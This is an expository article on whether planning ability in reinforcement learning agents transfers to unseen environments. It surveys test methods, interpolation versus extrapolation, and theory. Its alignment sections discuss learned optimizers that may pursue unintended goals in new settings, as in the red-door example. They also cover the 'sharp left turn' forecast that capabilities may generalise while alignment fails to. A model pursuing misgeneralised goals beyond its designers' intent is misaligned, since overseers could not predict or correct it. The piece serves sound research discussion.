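# Cross-environment transfer of planning competence in reinforcement learning agents

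## Planning, world models and unseen tasks

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Some agents become very good at tasks that require thinking several steps ahead, such as board games, puzzles and navigation. Cross-environment transfer of planning competence is the extent to which this ability carries over to tasks the agent wasn't trained on.

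A network trained to play chess cannot be used for Go without changes, because its input describes chess pieces on 64 squares and its output is a set of chess moves, while Go is played with stones on the 361 crossings of a grid. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with one algorithm and almost the same settings. Its developers encoded the board and moves from each game's rules and trained a separate network for each game. They reused the procedure for searching through future moves, but the Go network used nothing that the chess network had learned.

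Researchers could test whether the chess network's own planning carries over to Go in three ways. They could translate Go positions into a format the network accepts and see whether it plays sensibly at once. They could train it further on Go and see whether it learns faster than a network that starts from nothing. Or they could freeze its weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts), let it play a run of games, and see whether the tenth goes better than the first. These tests support different claims, and an agent could pass one while failing the other two.

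### The basic vocabulary

The environment is everything the agent acts on, such as a board, a maze or a simulated kitchen. Researchers usually describe it as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines this as M = (S, A, R, T, p). S is the set of possible states, and A is the set of actions available to the agent. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and p gives the probability of each starting state. R is the reward, a single number that the agent receives after each step. The reward defines the task, because training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour collects the most reward over time.

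A policy, written π(a | s), is the agent's rule for acting: it takes a state and returns a probability for each action. (Often the agent cannot see the whole state. The policy then works from an observation, such as the part of a maze in view.) A value function estimates how much reward lies ahead of a given state if the agent follows a given policy:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s ]

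The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A move that earns no immediate reward can still have a high value because it can lead to later rewards.

A world model is a function that predicts what follows from an action in a state, so in effect it stands in for T and R. Designers may supply it, as with the rules of chess, or the agent may learn it from experience. Planning means using the model to work out the consequences of possible actions before choosing one. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) describes this as using the model to construct imagined trajectories, or possible futures.

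*Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) treats any kind of planning as a procedure that takes a model m and a policy π and returns a policy that is better *according to m*. The procedure is not specific to any environment, so in principle it could run anywhere. But m usually comes from training on particular environments, and if it is wrong about a new one, the "improved" policy may be worse than π.

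### Three agents in one maze

Planning can happen at different times, and some agents act without it. A maze of six cells is enough to show the difference.

```
  A  ------  EXIT
  |            |
START          D
  |            |
  B  ------    C
```

The agent begins at START and receives a reward of 1 for entering EXIT and 0 otherwise. The upper route takes two moves and the lower takes four. With γ = 0.9, going up from START is worth 0.9 and going down is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73.

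The first agent has no model. It wanders, and whenever a move turns out well, it adjusts a stored value for that move. In the simplest version, the agent learns from its first trip along the lower route only that the last move, from D to EXIT, is good. On the next trip, some credit passes back to the move from C to D, and so on, so four trips go by before the move down from START has any value. Once training ends, the agent chooses the action with the highest stored value. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) describes this kind of choice as a lookup without reflection. Such an agent has a reactive policy, which maps observations to actions without comparing imagined futures.

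The second agent also stores values, but it keeps a record of where each move led, and this record is a world model. After walking each route once, it can rehearse by picking a remembered move, looking up the result in the model, and updating the stored value as if it had made the move. It repeats this until the values settle at 0.9 and 0.73. In this method, called background planning, the agent uses the model during training to improve a policy that then acts without search. At test time, the agent chooses its move from START by looking up stored values, just as the first agent does.

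The third agent has the same model and uses it to choose each move. At START, it simulates going up then right, which reaches the exit in two moves, and going down, right, up, up, which takes four. So it moves up, discards the calculation and plans again at A. This is decision-time planning, which Alver and Precup also call "planning in the now". *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction, based on whether the agent uses its model while interacting with the environment, to improve its actions there, or outside that interaction, to improve itself.

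The two styles were developed for different problems. Alver and Precup associate decision-time planning with board games and similar domains, where the designer knows the exact model and the agent has time to compute, and background planning with settings such as video games, where no model is supplied and the agent must respond quickly. Since agents began to learn their own models, researchers have applied both styles to the same tasks. According to Hamrick and colleagues, decision-time planners often adapt quickly to new situations but can fall short on tasks that need long-term reasoning, while background planners often learn from less data but remain brittle, like model-free agents, when test conditions differ from training. Many systems combine the two styles. AlphaZero and its successor MuZero, for instance, use tree search both to choose moves and to produce the network's training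 targets.

### Why behaviour does not settle it

All three agents go up and then right, so we could not tell them apart by their moves in this maze, however long we watched.

Changing the maze helps to some extent. Suppose a gate closes between A and EXIT, and the two agents with models receive the correction. The decision-time planner goes down at its next start. The background planner keeps going up until it has rehearsed with the corrected model long enough to lower the stored value of that move. The first agent, which has no model, also goes up and reaches the closed gate. If it is still learning, it needs several failures before its values shift; if its values are frozen, it keeps pushing at the gate indefinitely.

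An agent that goes straight down is not necessarily planning. Another reactive agent, which can see whether the gate is open and has trained on thousands of small mazes with open or closed gates, would also go down at once, because it has learned to do so when the gate is closed. Conversely, a decision-time planner whose model still shows the gate as open will walk up to it, just as an agent acting from habit would. A change of environment therefore tests the model, the planning procedure and the breadth of training together, and the result does not show which of them was responsible.

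A network may plan without any component that its designers would call a model. Guez and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, asked whether an agent with no explicit model, and no explicit simulation of one, could count as planning, and they looked for signs in its behaviour. For example, a planner should learn efficiently from small amounts of data and solve more problems if it has extra time to think before its first move. These signs are reasonable, but Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that other mechanisms, such as complex learned heuristics, could produce the same behaviour in the environments studied. Their own definition does not require an explicit model. It requires that the agent form plans, that it evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence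 what it does. Checking these conditions takes access to the network's internal activity, because the first two concern events inside the network and the third concerns a causal link between those events and the action.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on some objective. Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and not on its input-output behaviour. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap. The person who designed it did the searching, and the cap keeps water in very reliably without running any search itself.

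Because of this gap, it helps to have a second term that doesn't specify a mechanism. Planning competence is the ability to find and carry out action sequences that reach a goal, whatever internal process produces them. Most transfer experiments measure planning competence, so showing that an agent plans in the strict sense takes more evidence than a score.

### Testing an agent on something new

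Kirk and colleagues observe that much reinforcement learning research has tested agents in the exact environment used to train them. Elsewhere in machine learning, the standard practice is to keep training and test data separate. An agent could get a perfect score in the six-cell maze by memorising two moves. Evidence of transfer has to come from held-out tasks, which experimenters use only for testing. There are three main ways to run such a test.

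In a zero-shot test, the agent attempts a new task without practising it or changing its weights. Kirk and colleagues define this strictly, allowing no further training in the test environments and no data from them. A typical example is Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels. Under the standard protocol, an agent trains on 200 levels of a game and is then scored on the full range of levels. Success is direct evidence that the agent already had whatever the new levels required, although the score does not identify what that was.

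Zero-shot failure is harder to interpret, because an agent can score zero even when most of what it needs to plan is intact. Suppose the "up" button in the maze now moves the agent down. The decision-time planner's search still works perfectly, but its model is now false, so the agent sets off the wrong way.

Fine-tuning can reveal such hidden capacity. Experimenters continue training the old network on the new task, train a fresh network of the same design, and compare how fast the two improve. Kirk and colleagues note that research on transfer learning in reinforcement learning generally assumes some extra training in the target environment. In the rewired maze, an agent whose planning procedure had survived should recover quickly, since it would only have to relearn what its buttons do. But a quick recovery would not prove that planning had survived, because a network that has learned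 to recognise walls and openings has a head start in any maze, whether or not it plans. Faster learning shows that something carried over but does not identify what it was.

The third kind of test looks for in-context adaptation, in which an agent uses memory of recent experience to improve at a new task while its weights stay fixed. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy can be adaptive if it depends on the whole history of states, actions and rewards so far, for instance through a recurrent network, and not just on the current state. Such an agent might press "up" in the rewired maze, find itself at B, and press the correct buttons from then on. To show that memory causes the improvement, experimenters can compare the agent's later attempts with its first, and with those of an agent whose memory they wipe between attempts. Better later attempts would mean that training had given the agent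 a way of learning as well as a set of responses. But the agent might only be repeating whatever worked last time, which requires no planning.

The first and third tests overlap more than their names suggest. Kirk and colleagues' formalism allows policies that depend on their own history, so an agent may adapt during an episode that its testers call zero-shot. Scoring first and later attempts separately removes most of this ambiguity. All three tests also depend on how much the new task differs from the training tasks, which needs a separate criterion.

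### The interest for AI alignment

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have a particular reason to care whether an agent plans or follows learned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues explain why using evolution. On their account, plants carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Humans also run goal-directed search in their brains, so they do things that are completely new from the standpoint of evolution, such as building computers. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, but the contrast applies readily to trained agents.

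If an agent only repeats or mixes responses it learned in training, a thorough record of that training is a fair guide to what it will do elsewhere. An agent that plans will choose whichever plan scores best in an unfamiliar situation, provided its model still holds there, and that plan may not appear in the record. Predicting it requires knowing the agent's goal and its model.

An agent's goal may be hard to infer from its training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. Its training is equally consistent with the goal of reaching a door and the goal of reaching something red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might navigate to either as skillfully as it did in training.

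Their argument assumes that internal search is enough to give an agent a coherent objective, though they say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for that. The argument also depends on how well planning competence transfers, which is an empirical question. If the competence fades a short way outside the training tasks, an agent in an unfamiliar setting will mostly flounder, which can still do damage but looks like an ordinary malfunction. If the competence holds up, the agent will get something done there, and its habits in training will not be enough to predict what.

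## How to tell transfer from interpolation

Researchers tend to use "generalisation" for both interpolation and transfer. Interpolation is success on a held-out task when training densely covered the task's parts and most of their combinations. Transfer occurs when what an agent learned in training helps it succeed, or learn faster, on a task that needs a rule, mechanic or plan structure absent from training. Telling them apart requires knowledge of the training tasks as well as the agent's score.

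### Where the test environments come from

Let p(M) be a probability distribution over environments, where each environment M is a Markov decision process. In practice, p is often a program that produces a different maze or game level each time it runs. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021) describes the usual experiment. The experimenters draw training environments independently from p(M), then draw test environments from the same distribution, leaving out any the agent has already seen. The test is hard if p is varied and the training set is small. As the training set grows, it samples p densely and the test becomes much easier, because a new maze will probably resemble several old ones.

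Kirk and colleagues give each environment a label c, called its context, which may be a random seed or a list of settings such as the strength of gravity. A test of generalisation then consists of a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts. The generalisation gap is the difference between the agent's average reward R on the two:

GenGap(π) = R(π, training contexts) − R(π, test contexts)

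A small gap between training and test scores is a good sign only when the test score is high, because an agent that acts at random does about equally badly on both sets.

If the training and test environments come from the same distribution, the test mainly detects memorisation. Kirk and colleagues make this point about the common protocol of training on every seed except a few held-out ones, which they consider a weak test of generalisation. If the environments come from different distributions, as when an agent trains in a simulator and then controls a real robot, the agent may meet conditions that its training never sampled. Success then depends on some structure that the two settings share, and it is easy to invent pairs of environments that share nothing useful.

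In an example from Kirk and colleagues, either friction or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 during training while the other stays at 1. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation. A test with both at 0.5 is what they call combinatorial interpolation, because both values appeared in training but never together. A test with friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation, and they see no reason to expect a standard reinforcement learning agent to succeed at it.

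The middle case fits neither definition above. Training did not cover the combination of low friction and low gravity, so it isn't interpolation in the narrower sense. It is transfer only if the combination requires something new, such as a different way of walking. Many published tests are of this kind. If the generator takes only a random seed, experimenters may not know which combinations the training set lacked.

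### Four degrees of novelty

Anand and colleagues distinguish two kinds of generalisation by what varies across p(M). In procedural generalisation, the environments share the logic of their dynamics and rewards (walls block movement, coins earn points) but differ in layout and appearance. In task generalisation, they share dynamics and appearance but differ in the reward function, so a robot arm might have to push an object it previously had to pick up. The two categories overlap slightly, since Anand and colleagues mention new goal locations under both.

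Neither kind includes a change in the rules, where transfer is most interesting. A scale of four degrees covers rule changes as well.

| Degree | What changes | Example | What a planner can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The layout | An agent trained in many mazes enters one with different walls | Its knowledge of how moves work and what earns reward |
| 2 | The goal, under the same rules | The agent must fetch a key when it used to look for the exit | Its knowledge of how moves work |
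| 3 | The rules, with the same controls and observations | The floor turns to ice, so each move carries the agent to the next wall | Its search procedure and any part of its model that still holds |
| 4 | The rules, and also the controls or observations | A chess network has to play Go | At most its search procedure |

Kirk and colleagues' formalism covers the first three degrees but only part of the fourth, because it assumes that the set of actions stays fixed.

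A higher degree doesn't guarantee transfer. A test with a new friction value belongs to the third degree because it changes the rules, but an agent that has trained on a hundred nearby values is interpolating. Conversely, a new layout may require a kind of detour that no training maze did. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses a four-step scale for language models, running from transformations seen in training, through new compositions of them, to compositions with no familiar part. Judging transfer requires both that scale, which measures how much of the test occurred in training, and the degrees in the table, which describe what the experimenters changed.

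### 24,220 held-out goals

Suppose an agent's goals combine predicates, which are statements about its world that can be true or false, such as "the agent is holding the red ball" or "the door is open". There are 60 predicates, and a goal consists of any three of them, all of which must be true at once. The number of possible goals is

60 × 59 × 58 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 34,220.

The experimenters choose 10,000 goals at random for training and hold out the other 24,220. A high score on the held-out goals would look impressive, because the agent never practises them and they outnumber the training goals more than two to one.

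But each training goal contains three pairs of predicates, which makes 30,000 pairs in all, and only 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 different pairs exist, so each appears about 17 times. The chance that even one pair is missing from the training set is roughly three in a million. Every held-out goal also has 171 neighbours that differ from it in a single predicate, and about 50 of them are in the training set. An agent could do well on held-out goals by blending its responses to familiar pairs.

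Sometimes three predicates together require an order of actions that no two of them require. Suppose the agent has two hands and needs a free one to open a door, which then stays open. It can open the door before or after picking up either the red ball or the blue ball alone. To end up holding both balls with the door open, it has to open the door before it picks up the second ball.

Even this wouldn't be new to the agent. If there are ten objects to choose from, 45 goals combine an open door with two held objects, and about 13 of those would be in the training set. The agent could learn to open the door first from a goal with the green ball and the key, then do the same with the red and blue balls. To test for transfer, the experimenters would have to withhold all 45 goals and make sure the agent couldn't learn the same habit elsewhere, such as from a lever that needs a free hand.

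*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this form with a simulated robot. Each instruction named one of four objects, one of four containers and one of four buttons, which made 64 possible tasks. The robot had to put the object in the container and then press the button. After training on four tasks that together included each object, container and button once, it succeeded on under 1% of the held-out tasks. After training on 16 tasks that included every object-container, object-button and container-button pair exactly once, it succeeded on 78.2% of the other 48, almost the same as its overall success rate of 78.6% after training on all 64.

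The robot's network learned by imitating demonstrations, and it maps the instruction, camera images and robot's state directly to actions. So a policy with no built-in search can handle unseen combinations of three after training on the pairs within them. However, the steps were independent, and no combination needed a special order like the one in the door example. On another task, the right place for one object depended on where a second would go. Wang and colleagues found that a varied training set wasn't enough for this task and that the set also had to capture the relation between the two objects.

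*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that, for image generators, the number of distinct combinations in training matters more than the number of images. Generators trained on three quarters of the colour and shape combinations got every held-out combination right. The number of different combinations an agent practised may therefore be more useful for interpreting a test than the agent's total hours of practice.

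A combination that looks new can also be equivalent to one seen in training. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small networks to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters. For example, one operation keeps only the vowels, and another returns the most frequent letter. If the most frequent letter is a vowel, these two give the same result in either order, so two different sequences amount to the same function. Networks trained only on final answers seemed to handle unseen sequences well, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero when the researchers removed this overlap between training and test.

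Pruthi and colleagues conclude that "unseen" should refer to the function rather than the list of operations. For planning, the equivalent would be to compare the plans that two goals require, since goals with different descriptions may have the same solution.

### Does everything count as extrapolation?

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, challenge the idea that neural networks work by interpolating. They define interpolation using the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest convex shape that contains every training point, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. A model interpolates when a new data point lies inside the hull or on its edge, and extrapolates when the point lies outside.

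In high dimensions, almost every new point lies outside the hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for N points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the chance of a new point falling inside the hull tends to zero as d grows, unless N exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. With d = 100, that is roughly 11 trillion points. They found the same pattern in real data, using a trained image network that describes each picture with 512 numbers. When they used 10 of these numbers, 90% of test pictures from the ImageNet collection fell inside the hull of the training pictures, but only 1% did when they used 30. Since such networks still classify pictures well, Balestriero and colleagues argue that extrapolation in this sense is normal and a poor guide to performance. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already observed that high-dimensional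 data require extrapolation even when training and test examples share a distribution.

If this were the right definition, all 24,220 held-out goals would count as extrapolation. Each goal can be written as a row of 60 digits, with a 1 for each of its three predicates and a 0 everywhere else. A weighted average of training goals could equal a held-out goal only if every goal in the average had its 1s in the same three places, and no training goal does. The held-out goal therefore lies outside the hull, even though it has about 50 close neighbours in training. A goal with a predicate the agent had never encountered would also lie outside, so the hull test cannot distinguish that hard case from the easier one of a new combination of familiar predicates.

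I think the argument is a sound objection to the geometric definition, and Balestriero and colleagues themselves hope for definitions that match performance better. The objection doesn't affect a distinction based on which parts and combinations training covered.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the geometric claim as well. If data points lie along a curved wire, a new point halfway along the wire between two old ones is off the straight line that joins them, and so outside their hull. Measured along the wire, though, it is between them. Bonnasse-Gahot looked for such coordinates in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. He could compress the 128 numbers in a network's last hidden layer to eight, and sometimes four, with little loss of accuracy. In the compressed space, nearly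 all the test images fell inside the hull.

He also found that distance to the nearest training example generally predicted whether a network would be right, and was a better predictor than the hull test. This fits the idea of dense coverage, though his evidence comes only from small image classifiers. Distance between inputs would be a risky measure for planning. For example, closing one gate in the six-cell maze changes only one detail of what the agent sees but reverses its best first move.

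### Can training data buy the result?

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a test of skill reveals little about an agent's ability to generalise unless testers control for the agent's prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation. His example is a lookup table that responds to each new situation with the stored response to the most similar old one. The table can generalise to close neighbours, and extra data never improves that ability. But with unlimited data it could master any video game, because its developers could fill it with good actions for a dense sample of situations. Chollet says developers can "buy" skill with training data or built-in knowledge.

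His main example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet distinguishes three strengths of generalisation. Local generalisation handles new examples from a known and densely sampled distribution. Broad generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators could not foresee. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract similarities with earlier ones. He classes tests on unseen game levels as local because they use new samples from a known distribution rather than a substantially new task. He adds that developers who have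 the level generator can cheat on such tests by producing as much training data as they like. Requiring a substantially new task would rule out most tests of the first degree, however well the agent performed.

He also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers. The definition of transfer above requires only that the situation be new to the system, because it concerns what the agent learned in training. The developers' contribution still affects how to interpret a success. For example, if they give a planner the exact rules of a new game, a win is evidence about its search but not about whether it could have learned the rules.

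*Disassociating performance from compositional feature learning* (2025) gives a small example of built-in skill. A network scored almost perfectly on one out-of-distribution test, but its interpretable final layer showed that it had relied on a task-specific bias engineered by its designers and had not learned reusable parts.

However, extensive training doesn't show that an agent is a lookup table, even though it is compatible with one. Chollet's table has a fixed reach by design, but a network may learn something more reusable as its training becomes more varied. In Wang and colleagues' 16-task experiment, no held-out task shared more than two of its three elements with any training task, so a system that copied the nearest training task would have got at least one element wrong every time. The robot's 78.2% is therefore hard to explain as a lookup of whole instructions, although it isn't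 evidence of planning either.

Chollet judged in 2019 that deep learning systems generalised only locally, but he allowed that later ones might do better. He wanted researchers to demonstrate any such improvement by measuring how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about his proposal, expresses doubt that intelligence reduces to this efficiency. Readers who share that doubt may still want to know how much training produced a score.

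### Five checks on a reported success

These arguments suggest five questions to ask when an agent succeeds on a task it has not trained on.

1. Did training cover the parts of the task? A thorough answer counts combinations as well as single parts. For their sequences of operations, Pruthi and colleagues compare how often each neighbouring pair (a, b) occurs in the test set and the training set:

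   D = Σ P_test(a, b) × log [ P_test(a, b) / P_train(a, b) ]

D is zero if the training and test frequencies match, and infinite if the test contains a pair that was absent from training. Accuracy fell steadily as D rose, even for networks that had learned to write out the intermediate steps.

2. Is there a reactive control? If an agent without planning does equally well after the same training, the test gives no reason to credit planning. Anand and colleagues built such a control for MuZero. It had the same network architecture and the same way of reusing past experience, but it learned action values directly and chose moves without tree search. The comparison matters because planning helped more with new layouts than with new tasks.

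3. How lenient is the measure of success? Some tests count a goal as achieved if it holds at any moment in an episode. Suppose an agent that wanders at random has a 1% chance of meeting the goal at each of 100 independent moments. It will succeed in 63% of episodes. A score therefore needs a comparison with random behaviour, and preferably some account of whether the agent stays at the goal once it gets there.

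4. Could pretraining have supplied the knowledge? Language models learn from huge collections of text whose contents outsiders mostly don't know. Pruthi and colleagues note that a correct answer to an apparently new combination might then reflect a combination the model had already seen. An agent that plays an unfamiliar game well may likewise have read a guide to it. Rules invented for the test reduce this risk, provided they are not a familiar game under new names.

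5. Did a human instructor supply the plan? "Get the parcel out of the locked room" leaves the agent to work out that it needs the key. "Pick up the key, unlock the door and fetch the parcel" does that work for it. Wang and colleagues' robot received its object, container and button in the order in which it had to use them, so its success shows that it could carry out new sequences of steps, but it did not have to find them.

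## Theoretical arguments that planning should generalise

Some alignment researchers expect planning competence to transfer well to new environments. They argue that an agent that faces many different situations needs either a great many separate habits or one procedure that models each situation and searches for actions that reach the goal. They expect training to favour the single procedure, because it takes less information to describe and training tends to find solutions with short descriptions. They conclude that the procedure should also work in situations that didn't appear in training, because it works out each answer afresh.

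### The cost of many habits

Hubinger and colleagues give a small mathematical model of why varied training might favour search. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of options still under consideration. Suppose training covers N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, and has P bits to spend in total. It can spend them on tuning a habit for each situation. Or it can spend f(x) of them on building a procedure that contributes x bits of search whenever the agent acts. The tuning has to be shared out among all N situations, while the search applies in full to whichever one the agent is in. Each situation therefore gets

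(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits of optimisation, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest.

Suppose P = 1,000 bits and each bit of search takes 100 bits to build, so training can build at most 10 bits of search. Search alone then provides 10 bits for each situation, however many situations there are. Habits alone provide 100 bits for each situation when there are 10 situations, but only 1 bit for each when there are 1,000. The two provide the same amount at N = 100 situations, and search provides more when N is larger.

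Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that the cost f(x) does not depend on N, on the grounds that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment. This is reasonable for mazes with different walls, since one model of how moves work serves for all of them. If the situations have different rules, however, the agent needs a model of each, or a way to learn one, and that cost may grow with N. The calculation therefore gives some reason to expect search to cope with new layouts and goals, but much less reason to expect it to cope with new rules, because the calculation leaves out the cost of modelling them, which is most of the difficulty.

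The argument from short descriptions applies even when training is not varied. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained on a single, very long maze. A list of left and right turns for 10,000 junctions takes 10,000 bits, whereas a program that finds a route through any maze might fit into 2,000. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, the agent could learn a general method for solving mazes from that one maze.

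The saving depends on the task. A few simple rules give perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so search has nothing to add there.

### Whether training would find the search procedure

Several features of training favour simple solutions. Designers often penalise complexity directly or make parts of a network share weights, and networks tend to fit simple functions even without such measures. But speed can matter as well as simplicity, and Hubinger and colleagues expect that pressure to answer quickly would favour heuristics worked out in advance. They also speculate that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can be an optimizer.

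A program can repeat one short instruction a thousand times, but a circuit without loops has to lay out all thousand steps. A network that passes information once from input to output resembles the circuit, so a search that can be written as a short program may require a very large network. Recurrent networks can reuse the same weights at every step and store intermediate results, and Hubinger and colleagues think such memory makes search more likely.

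Even if a network could represent a search procedure, gradient descent, the usual training method, might not produce one. It adjusts the weights in small steps, most of which have to improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues concede that a large part of an optimisation algorithm may need to be in place before it improves anything, whereas a heuristic such as "turn towards the exit if you can see it" helps at once. Training may therefore accumulate shallow rules that each improve the score, and never produce the compact procedure that could replace them.

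Some evidence supports this objection. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests for a world model by looking at how a trained network adapts to new tasks, since a network with a true model should learn related tasks easily. By this test, a network trained on the board game Othello relied on heuristics rather than the state of the board. Yet Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, cite earlier research on an Othello network that did represent the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match, even for positions outside its training distribution. The two findings are compatible, since a network might track the board for one purpose but use shortcuts when it learns something else.

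One reply to the objection is that a preference for heuristics may weaken with scale. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) studies language models that judge how sentences relate by how many words they share, a rule that fails for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Larger models and models trained for longer relied on this rule less. However, this is one heuristic in one area of language, and the models may have replaced it with either a general procedure or a better shortcut.

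Designers can also hand-code the search. Hubinger and colleagues observe that the best programs for chess, shogi and Go used hand-coded tree search because tuned heuristics alone did not scale to those games. An agent with built-in search does not have to discover it through training, but the search may still fail in an unfamiliar environment.

### Search in unfamiliar surroundings

A search procedure needs a correct model of the environment it runs in, or the agent will set off in the wrong direction, as in the rewired maze. Searching further ahead doesn't help, because model errors compound over long plans.

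Defenders of the argument can answer that a good planner corrects its model as it acts. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that a network needs less built-in knowledge of its environment's important features if it can determine them while it runs. But such an agent must have learned, in addition to search, how to explore and how to revise a model from a few observations, and the comparison of resource requirements left out both skills.

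In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the alignment researcher Nate Soares predicts that AI systems will at some point begin to work very well "in domains really far beyond the environments of their training". He calls this the "sharp left turn" and compares it with the way humans, unlike chimpanzees, reshape the world. He also predicts that the systems' alignment will not carry over along with their skill. Soares says he is summarising his view, not arguing for it, so support for the forecast has to come from elsewhere. Much of the debate has been about evolution.

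Hubinger and colleagues' contrast between plants and humans also illustrates the effect of variety. They argue that because the natural world is so varied, the policies that evolution tuned directly had to be very simple, and more complex behaviour came from animals that did some of the optimisation themselves.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) disputes the stronger version, in which evolution produced a human learning process that gained capabilities much faster than evolution could add them, and gradient descent will do the same inside a network. Pope objects that animals had always learned a great deal in their lifetimes, but nearly all of it was lost when they died. Human culture removed that bottleneck, and capabilities rose sharply. Gradient descent never had the bottleneck, because it stores what a network learns in weights that carry over to the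 next training step.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one episode in human history doesn't make evolution useless as evidence, and that dismissing it on those grounds would also rule out most arguments from comparable cases. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, finds reasons for both reassurance and concern in an improved version of the evolution analogy. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy or supervision an AI system will have.

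The analogy shows that one optimisation process can produce another that plans successfully in new settings, because this has happened once. But we can't infer from a single case how much variety in training is enough, or whether gradient descent would need the same conditions.

### What adapting to new conditions requires

The argument so far assumes that capable agents have world models, which not everyone accepts. Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) recall in *General agents contain world models*. On that view, intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action without any internal representation.

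As Richens, Abel and colleagues explain, the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 concerns controllers whose actions depend deterministically on the state, and a controller that always does the same thing would qualify. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it, although people sometimes cite it against Brooks as if it did.

Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result about agents that adapt to changed conditions. Their agent makes a single decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and on features of its environment. A causal Bayesian network describes these features, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each feature given its direct causes. Conditions change through local interventions, which alter a feature by a rule that refers to no other feature, such as fixing the temperature at 20 degrees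 or raising it by 5. Interventions can also be mixed, so that one happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent learns which change has occurred and responds with a policy for it.

The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- The decision does not influence the features that affect the payoff.
- No single policy is best in every possible environment, since otherwise the agent could adapt without learning anything.
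- The agent does well under every mixture of local interventions.

If the agent's policies are optimal, anyone who knows the payoff function can use them to reconstruct the entire causal network behind the payoff. This holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions are finely tuned and have probability zero under any smooth distribution of environments. If the agent's expected payoff falls short of the optimum by at most δ, its policies yield an approximate network, which may omit weak causal links. The error in each of the network's probabilities is at most γ(δ), where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly for small δ.

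The proof looks for the point at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose low air pressure brings rain with an unknown probability p, and the agent decides whether to carry an umbrella. It receives 1 for an umbrella in the rain or no umbrella in dry weather, and 0 otherwise. If we force the pressure to be low, carrying the umbrella is better by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If we also force the weather to be dry, leaving it at home is better by 1. Now we force only the pressure with probability q, and both with probability 1 − q. The two choices are equally good when

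q(2p − 1) = 1 − q.

If the agent's decision switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8. We can repeat the procedure with the pressure forced high. If the probability of rain is different, pressure must be a cause of rain, and we learn this just by watching what the agent does with its umbrella.

The theorem assumes that the agent's actions do not change the state of the environment, just as carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. This excludes tasks such as chess and mazes, where moves change the state, and such tasks are the usual setting for planning. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem could be extended to them, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proof.

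They also stress that the training data must contain enough information to identify the causal network. Records of pressure and rainfall are usually not enough to determine which causes the other, so an agent trained only on such records could not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem therefore states what robust adaptation requires but does not guarantee that any training method can achieve it.

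### What pursuing many goals requires

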